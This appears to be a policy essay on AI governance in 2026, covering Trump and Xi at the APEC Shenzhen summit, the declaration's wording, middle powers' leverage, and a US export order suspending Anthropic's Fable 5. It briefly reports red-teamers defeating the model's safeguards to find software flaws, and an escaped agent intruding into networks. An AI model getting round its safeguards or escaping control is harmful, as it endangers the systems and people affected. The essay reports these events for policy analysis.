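On 19 November, Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", which he said needed very careful management. He also said the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", short for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which took the quotations from White House press pool reports, he announced no new executive action or bill and named no rule he wanted to withdraw.

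His position on global rules had not changed since the UN speech, but his tone had softened a little. In New York he had compared people who warn about AI to the inventors of hoaxes, but in Shenzhen he accepted that some of the danger was real.

Trump went further in a Fox News interview the same day, saying that he and Xi both backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which cited Reuters. Asked about working with Democrats on American legislation, he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards but objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value.

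These statements are hard to reconcile if "robust regulation" means any rule with legal force. They fit together better if Trump mainly objects to rules that other countries write or that cost American companies a great deal. If so, he could accept a duty to report serious incidents, or even a few weeks of outside testing, since neither would cost close to trillions. But he has not said which rules he considers reasonable, and a remark in a television interview commits him to very little. He may also have told each audience what it wanted to hear.

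### Xi's two messages

Xi spoke to the APEC leaders mainly about growth. He called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", urged members to use AI to upgrade their industries and asked them to let data flow more easily across borders. He also promised $20 million for APEC cooperation, IANS reported. That is about as much as Australia has given its AI Safety Institute for four years, but the APEC money must support clean energy and small businesses as well as digital technology.

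Xi raised AI safety when he met Trump later that day. According to News Made Clear's summary of the Chinese embassy's account, he called for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

Separating the two messages made sense because most APEC members have no frontier developer to restrain and want access to useful AI, while Trump is the only other leader whose country's companies are at or near the frontier. The separation also fits China's earlier proposals for global governance, which emphasized access.

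Xi's appeal to Trump was about as vague as Albanese's in September, and the embassy's account contains no specific new rules. Xi has less excuse for being vague because, unlike Albanese, who has no frontier laboratory to offer, he could order Chinese developers to admit outside evaluators or report incidents, and then ask Trump to do the same.

The dispute over chips made such an exchange less likely. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), a Reuters report. Export controls stop companies from shipping such chips to China, but a Chinese developer could rent them in a third country and use them over the internet. The US government regards this as a loophole.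 Closing it also affects the countries that host the data centres, including some APEC members.

The meeting was friendly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug, but AI chips and export controls were still in dispute afterwards. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Their officials were due to hold another round of the AI dialogue that month.

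### Humans in military decisions

The most definite news about AI came on 20 November, the day after the summit, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report.

If Beijing understands the agreement in the same way, it is a real advance on the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would also cover decisions such as which target a drone attacks or whether a missile battery fires. It also addresses a subject that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI has to leave out, and is the closest Trump and Xi have come to answering Guterres's warning about killer robots.

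"Involved" is a weak word, however. An officer with five seconds to approve a list of fifty targets is involved in the decision but can hardly check it. In Lima, the two presidents had affirmed human *control* over nuclear use, which is a higher standard. Neither country could easily tell from outside whether the other was complying, because a weapon that waits for a human order can look exactly like one that does not. Bessent's description also comes from the American side, and the two governments' accounts of the September summit did not fully match, so it would be wise to wait for Beijing's wording.

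### Albanese's speech to business leaders

Albanese addressed the APEC CEO Summit, a business conference held alongside the leaders' meeting. He called the economic potential of AI "enormous" and said Australia was ready to pursue it with the other members. APEC could help ensure that advances in AI raised output and employment throughout the region, according to EconoTimes' *Australia's Albanese Urges APEC Cooperation to Share AI Benefits* (2026). He also presented Australia's planned standards, which he said would encourage investment and safe use, and protect communities and the environment from the effects of large data centres.

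Albanese linked Australia's work with foreign partners to reducing barriers to access and addressing the risks of AI. Xinhua's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人会议周巡礼* (2026) ("A review of the 2026 APEC leaders' week") paraphrased him as saying that no economy could manage the current wave of technological change alone, and that economies needed to work together to develop AI and respond to its risks. Xinhua did not specify where he said this.

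EconoTimes reported no appeal to the United States and China, though its account of the speech is short. Albanese had singled out the "big two giants" in September and spoken of humanity, but in Shenzhen he addressed all APEC members and spoke mainly of prosperity. His theme was still cooperation, but as a way to benefit from AI rather than to control it.

The setting explains much of the change. APEC is an economic forum, Albanese's audience were business executives, and his host was one of the two governments he would have been urging to act. Since September, Washington and Beijing had also agreed on a dialogue, so a general call for them to talk would have sounded out of date.

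But Albanese could have asked for something more specific. Both presidents were at the summit, and their governments had agreed to an incident channel without publishing what counts as an incident. After the Medicare intrusion, he could reasonably have asked the two governments to publish their criteria and to warn other countries whose systems an escaped agent had entered. That request would also have suited a business audience, because companies own many of the networks at risk.

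### Beef, and a larger meeting the day before

Albanese was due to hold his fifth formal meeting with Xi on 20 November, and beef was likely to take up much of it. China had imposed an annual quota on Australian beef from 2026. Importers had used up that year's 205,000 tonnes by June, and further shipments faced a 55% tariff. The Australian Meat Industry Council estimated that the quota could cost exporters about $1 billion a year, according to AAP's *Tough act to follow* (2026). AAP's preview of the meeting did not list AI among the expected subjects, and it is unclear whether the two leaders discussed it.

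If Albanese did have to choose, it was reasonable to put beef first. Xi can change a quota on Australian beef at little cost to China, and Australian farmers would notice the difference within months. Xi would probably have answered a general request about AI by repeating what he had already said in public, that humans must stay in control.

The meeting received little attention because Xi had met Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, at the same guesthouse a day earlier, in the first such meeting between leaders of the three countries. Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reported that the three-way meeting overshadowed the whole summit, including the discussions of trade and AI. The subjects it listed as those the three were likely to focus on included nuclear arms and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, but not AI.

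Trump said at the meeting that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use. The remark is relevant to the comparison between AI and the nuclear treaty because he proposed these talks on the same day that he rejected global rules for AI. He evidently does not object to every limit on American power. He seems to prefer limits that a few powerful leaders negotiate directly, which leaves some room for an AI agreement with Xi and very little for one that starts at the UN.

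### Chen Xu's "consensus"

On 17 November, the day before the leaders' meeting opened, a Chinese official announced that APEC members had reached an "important consensus" on AI. Chen Xu, a former Chinese ambassador to the UN who chaired APEC's meetings of senior officials in 2026, told reporters that members had discussed "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI". Stan (2026) pointed out in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* that he gave no details of what they had agreed. Members may have discussed safe deployment without agreeing on how to achieve it.

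The best evidence of what they agreed is the Shenzhen Outlook, the declaration that the leaders adopted two days later. Xinhua reported that the vote was unanimous, so the United States must have supported it. APEC works by consensus, and no declaration would have been possible without US support. But the declaration committed the United States to almost nothing. In it, the leaders reaffirm that APEC's principles are "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building", according to the English text published by APEC (2026).

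They deal with AI under the heading of innovation, where they make three main points:

- They encourage members to deal with leaks of data, fraud on the internet and the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies".
- They support "human-centric innovation, responsible approaches, and the adoption of digital and emerging technologies".
- They commend the APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030), which they had adopted a year earlier.

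The first point covers a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital, but not an accident such as the Hugging Face break-in. The leaders did not mention loss of control in this part of the declaration, or call for testing, outside evaluation or incident reports. "Human-centric" is much looser than human control, since a company can design a product around people's needs and still be unable to stop it.

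Albanese could take some satisfaction from another sentence, in which the leaders recognise the importance of respecting intellectual property rights when developing these technologies. Australian artists could cite it in their dispute with AI companies, and American companies could cite it against Chinese developers they accuse of copying their models, but the wording doesn't settle either dispute.

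### A missing word

In the English version of the innovation passage, the leaders use "AI" only once, in the name of the initiative. Elsewhere they write "digital and emerging technologies". In the Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), however, the warning about deliberate misuse refers to "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies".

The Americans probably influenced this wording. Trump's September order to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" would have made it awkward for his officials to approve a new text that used "AI" throughout. Other governments had no reason to adopt his term, but everyone could sign a text that said "digital and emerging technologies". Leaders had been willing to use "AI" in 2025, when they opened APEC's AI initiative by recognising "AI's potential to fundamentally reshape economies worldwide". This explanation is an inference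 from the timing, and the drafters may just have wanted a phrase that also covered other technologies.

The broader term weakens the warning, because a government can say that it is addressing the misuse of "digital and emerging technologies" if it prosecutes people who send fraudulent text messages. China had also wanted more from the summit. A few days before, its foreign ministry said it was seeking practical results on AI and other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026).

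The leaders also endorsed a statement on technology and employment. In it, they promised to expand training, protect workers' rights and help small businesses adopt new tools, but did not mention the safety of AI models. According to Xinhua's Chinese text, APEC's working group on human resources has the main responsibility for follow-up. That is a sensible choice for retraining workers, but the group has no obvious expertise in testing frontier models.

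APEC had paid more attention to safety in July, at a forum on AI in the Chinese city of Chengdu. According to APEC, participants issued a statement encouraging cooperation in four areas, one of which included the secure development of AI. But the participants included business leaders and researchers as well as ministers, so the statement carries less political weight than a declaration by presidents and prime ministers.

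### The G20 summit in Florida

The next large meeting of leaders is the G20 summit, which Trump is due to host at his golf resort near Miami in mid-December. In December 2025 the US State Department announced three themes for the American G20 presidency: less regulation, affordable energy and new technologies. AI fits the third theme, so it will probably come up, but mainly as a source of growth. By September, Washington had asked the G20 not to govern AI, and because it also wants less regulation, it is unlikely to propose common safety rules.

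Several of the governments attending could still raise them. Albanese, the leaders of Canada and Germany, the Turkish foreign minister and the president of the European Commission had all signed the September statement. South Africa, another G20 member, had also signed, but Trump said in 2025 that he would not invite it to Florida. Every member present normally has to agree to a joint declaration, so the United States could keep any request for mandatory testing out of it. Britain wants common global principles for AI and will have more control over the agenda when it takes over the presidency in 2027.

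## Whether middle powers can move the United States and China

Albanese told *Insiders* that middle powers have an important role in reducing the risks of AI. Australia has twice played such a role in arms control, when it started a group of countries to control chemical exports in 1985 and when it rescued a nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996. But the United States supported Australia both times, and China did too in 1996. The United States opposes global controls on AI, so middle powers would have to change its mind. They own several things that the US and China need, but most of these countries depend on American technology and military protection.

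### The Australia Group

Early in 1984, a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries then restricted exports of these ingredients, but their rules differed and buyers looked for ways around them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Australia Group's own history. The group now has 42 countries and the EU as members, and its lists also cover biological agents and equipment.

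The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* describes two rules from 2002. Under the "no undercut" rule, a member that wants to approve an export must first consult any member that has refused the same export. Otherwise a careful country would lose the sale to a careless one. The "catch-all" rule requires members to be able to stop any export that a buyer might use for chemical or biological weapons, even if it is not on any list.

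The Australia Group has no charter, its guidelines are not legally binding, and China and Russia are not members. Many developing countries complain that it obstructs peaceful trade. It also failed to prevent Iraq from killing thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja in 1988, or Syria from using sarin in 2013. The Australian Foreign Minister's *40th anniversary of the Australia Group* (2025) says the group has played a "pivotal role" in preventing the spread of such weapons, but nobody can prove this, and the Arms Control Association says the effect is hard to gauge. Still, the controls must have delayed some weapons programmes and made them more expensive.

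The no-undercut rule would be worth copying for AI. Suppose Norway refuses to host a training run because the developer won't admit outside evaluators. Today the developer could take the project to Canada, but under a no-undercut rule Canada would have to consult Norway before accepting it. The two countries could make such a pact without American or Chinese permission. However, the 15 countries that met in 1985 already had export controls, and Australia only had to help align them. Few middle powers have rules for frontier AI yet, and Australia has only promised to introduce them.

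### The test-ban treaty

In August 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at a 61-nation conference in Geneva, so Australia asked the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, to take up the text. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the five declared nuclear powers thought the treaty had enough support to go ahead despite India's veto.

Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, presented the text on 9 September with 126 sponsors. He told the Assembly that India had every right to reject the treaty but could not prevent others from accepting it. He stressed that the text was identical to the one from Geneva, so that nobody could dismiss it as an Australian treaty. The sponsors kept to that text. The Marshall Islands, which American tests had badly contaminated, had its own concerns but proposed no amendments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records* (1996) show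 that China listed four complaints about the text but supported it anyway, while saying that bypassing Geneva should not set a precedent.

The Assembly adopted the treaty the next day by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The United States and China voted in favour, and India, Bhutan and Libya voted against (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996).

The treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it and nine, including the United States and China, have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 have taken place in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

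The test-ban treaty's organisation credits the treaty and its monitoring with helping to create "a powerful global norm" against nuclear testing (CTBTO, 2026). That is probably true, but all five declared nuclear powers had carried out their last full test before the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty. The treaty made an existing restraint harder to abandon, but it did not stop India from testing again in 1998.

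Butler needed only a way around one objector, because all five of those powers had accepted a finished text. Albanese has no such text, and the United States, which has the best AI models, objects to global AI controls.

### Chip-making machines

The Dutch company ASML makes machines that use light to print circuits on chips. It is the only manufacturer of the most advanced of these machines, which every leading AI chip requires, and the Dutch government licenses its exports. The Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, could therefore in principle slow AI development in both the United States and China.

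The Dutch have already used this power on China, but mainly because the US wanted them to. They have never let ASML sell its most advanced machines there, and in 2023 they also restricted the best of its older immersion DUV machines. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes Dutch and Japanese controls as partly a response to American pressure. According to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. The Dutch could expect little help from the largest EU countries, which were more worried about their car industries.

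Members of the US Congress now want to go further with the MATCH Act, which would force allies to tighten controls on China or face American restrictions on their own equipment. The Netherlands, which has perhaps the most leverage in AI of any country, has spent much of the year defending its right to decide how to use it. Dutch Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill (The Star (2026), *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*). By November his government was calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

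Using this leverage against Washington would be much riskier. For example, the Dutch could withhold chipmaking machines from American factories until the US accepted outside testing of AI models. But ASML relies on American parts, and Tom's Hardware notes that under the MATCH Act a company that defied the rules could lose US components, software or customers. Existing factories would also keep making chips, so the pressure would take years to build.

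Pressuring China is also expensive for middle powers. China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, that autumn, Beijing blocked exports of its chips and European carmakers began to run short of them. The Dutch government suspended the takeover order within two months.

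A more modest idea would be to license exports of new machines only to chip factories that report who buys large numbers of their AI chips. Inspectors would need these records to count compute, and the factories would lose little by keeping them.

### Critical minerals

Australia mines about a third of the world's lithium and has one of the few large producers of rare earths outside China. Data centres use lithium in backup batteries and rare earths in the magnets of disk drives and cooling fans. In October 2025 Albanese and Trump signed an agreement to develop Australian mines and processing plants, because the United States wants to depend less on China. Canada and Chile also have minerals to offer.

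China refines most of the world's rare earths, and its export restrictions in 2025 helped bring Washington to a trade truce. Australia has no comparable market power. If it refused to sell minerals to the US, it would push American buyers back towards China and endanger mines that need American investment.

Withholding minerals from China would be just as painful for Australia, because Chinese refineries buy most of its lithium ore. Australian exporters also remember 2020, when Beijing began blocking their coal, barley and wine in a political dispute. Some restrictions lasted about four years. Minerals can earn Albanese goodwill in Washington, but he would probably use most of it on tariffs and defence.

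### Sites and energy for data centres

AI companies are looking abroad for land, electricity and planning permission. Norway and Canada have hydropower, Australia has sun and space, and the United Arab Emirates has cheap energy and a lot of money. The Emirates became the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme to build huge data centres. Chatham House calls this alignment "from a position of strength", but the Emirates still need American chips, and the US government decides whether they get them.

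A host country could require companies to admit evaluators and report incidents as a condition of training large models there. Australia proposed something similar in its September consultation. The drawback is lost investment, since no American developer has to train a model in Australia. An agreement among host countries not to undercut each other's requirements would help, but only if the Gulf states joined, and they have been competing hard for this investment.

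Chinese companies mostly train their models in China. Some rent advanced chips in other countries, which gives the host countries a little influence over the companies, but the American restrictions of 16 November are meant to prevent these rentals.

### Access to markets

The EU has the most leverage of this kind. It has about 450 million people, and its AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on makers of general-purpose models. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so a company may find it easier to apply some European safety measures everywhere.

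Trump has tried to deter such rules. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after he broke off trade talks. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations hurt American companies. Australia, with a much smaller market than the EU, would find it even harder to resist this pressure alone.

Market access gives middle powers less influence over Beijing, since anyone can download many of the best Chinese models for free. Australia banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices in 2025, but such a ban gives DeepSeek little reason to change how it trains its models.

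Hass (2025), a former White House adviser on China, suggests that Southeast Asian governments take a quieter approach and warn both powers that heavy regulation or capricious decisions will discourage long-term investment in their technology. The warning is easy to give, and it is believable because the region buys from both. But it would do more to make American and Chinese suppliers reliable than to make their models safe.

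### Votes at the UN

Middle powers and small states have most of the votes in the General Assembly, and in February 2026 they used those votes to appoint the scientific panel on AI over American objections. But the Assembly cannot order the United States to do anything, and a government that rejects "globalist" control may even welcome being outvoted.

Votes may work better on China, which wants to be seen as a supporter of the UN. A resolution asking every country with frontier developers to report serious AI incidents would carry little risk for its sponsors beyond irritating the United States, and would force China to choose between secrecy and siding with the majority. But China might well support the resolution and then report nothing. Its complaint in 1996 about bypassing a consensus body also suggests that it is less willing to accept majority decisions that might bind it.

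### Safety institutes

Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and others have public institutes that study advanced AI. Their influence comes from evidence, because a government that has tested a model itself can argue with the developer, or with Washington, about specific results. The British institute has done the most in this area. In the weeks before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the institute, the US government and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

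This work costs less than a trade dispute, but it depends on the company's consent, and a company may withhold its next model from an institute that publishes an embarrassing result. Anyone can test open Chinese models without consent, so Australia's institute could publish a careful report on how easily users can remove the models' safeguards. Chinese developers who want foreign customers would have some reason to read it.

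The British tests evidently did not settle the matter in Washington, where officials restricted Fable 5 three days after its release.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

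The US government based its order on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns that such an order can cover software that sends work to a model automatically. An Australian bank with Fable 5 built into its coding tools would have lost access to it overnight.

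The US Department of Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was never on general sale, came back first for a set of American organisations. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". That same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request.

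Washington was worried about a security flaw and was not punishing its allies, so the episode is weak evidence that it would cut off Australia over a vote at the UN. But the episode shows that the United States can do so in an evening, and the order made no exception for citizens of friendly countries. Any government that wants to pressure Washington has to take that into account.

Using this power often would hurt the US, because customers who cannot rely on American models may turn to Chinese ones, which nobody can switch off once downloaded. This alternative gives middle powers some protection, but they would get weaker models and come to depend on Chinese developers for updates.

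Chips are harder to replace than models. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes how India, Singapore and Malaysia faced American caps in 2025 on the number of advanced chips they could buy, until the Trump administration reconsidered. Defence is the deepest dependence. Australia plans to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines, and a US president has to approve the transfer. There is no public sign that Washington has linked the submarines to AI policy, but if it could bring Ukraine into a negotiation about chip machines, Australian officials would be unwise to rule out such a link.

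### The case for coalitions

Researchers who want middle powers to have more influence mostly accept that no such country can do much alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends small groups of countries that trust each other and have complementary strengths. For example, the Netherlands could contribute chipmaking machines, Britain testing expertise and Australia minerals.

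Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws the same lesson from past cyber crises, and its October article, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), calls for Britain to lead the effort. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) focuses more on "swing states" that could mediate between the American and Chinese approaches. An American ally such as Australia could more plausibly join a coalition than mediate.

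All these plans assume that their members want roughly the same thing and will stay together even if one gets a better offer. Experience so far is discouraging. Chatham House has observed that middle powers do not seek alliances with each other to gain leverage over the US and China, and the Dutch stood largely alone in 2023.

The MATCH Act is a good test of whether that has changed. According to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, Sjoerdsma is now working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and may consider countermeasures with the EU if it passes. If Congress drops the bill or exempts the allies, the case for coalitions will look much stronger.

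Even then, the coalition would have protected ASML's sales to China, which has nothing to do with keeping AI under control. Much of the research is similarly limited to how middle powers can keep a choice of suppliers and some technology of their own. A coalition could achieve that without bringing about the change Albanese wanted in how the United States and China behave towards each other.

### The case for leaving it to the two powers

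The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The June order supports his argument, as does the September summit, where Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel without any visible help from a middle power.

Scher and colleagues favour a small agreement. They describe the United States and China as the primary actors in any AI agreement, and think that one with fewer parties could respond faster as the technology changes. Every extra government with a say would slow decisions about models that may be out of date within a year.

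A direct deal also looks more plausible if it requires little trust. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in safety cooperation even if it does not trust China, share frontier models or slow its own development. Albanese's quoted remarks did not include this appeal to American self-interest, which an ally can make in Washington without threatening anyone.

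The sceptics are right that only the US and China can decide to restrain their own developers. But once the two countries agreed on limits, they would need Dutch and Japanese export controls, and access to data centres in countries such as Australia, to keep dangerous development from moving elsewhere. Scher and colleagues allow for this by leaving room on their proposed governing council for states with "specific leverage over AI development". Middle powers would therefore have more bargaining power after a US–China deal than they have now, when neither government is asking them to help enforce one.
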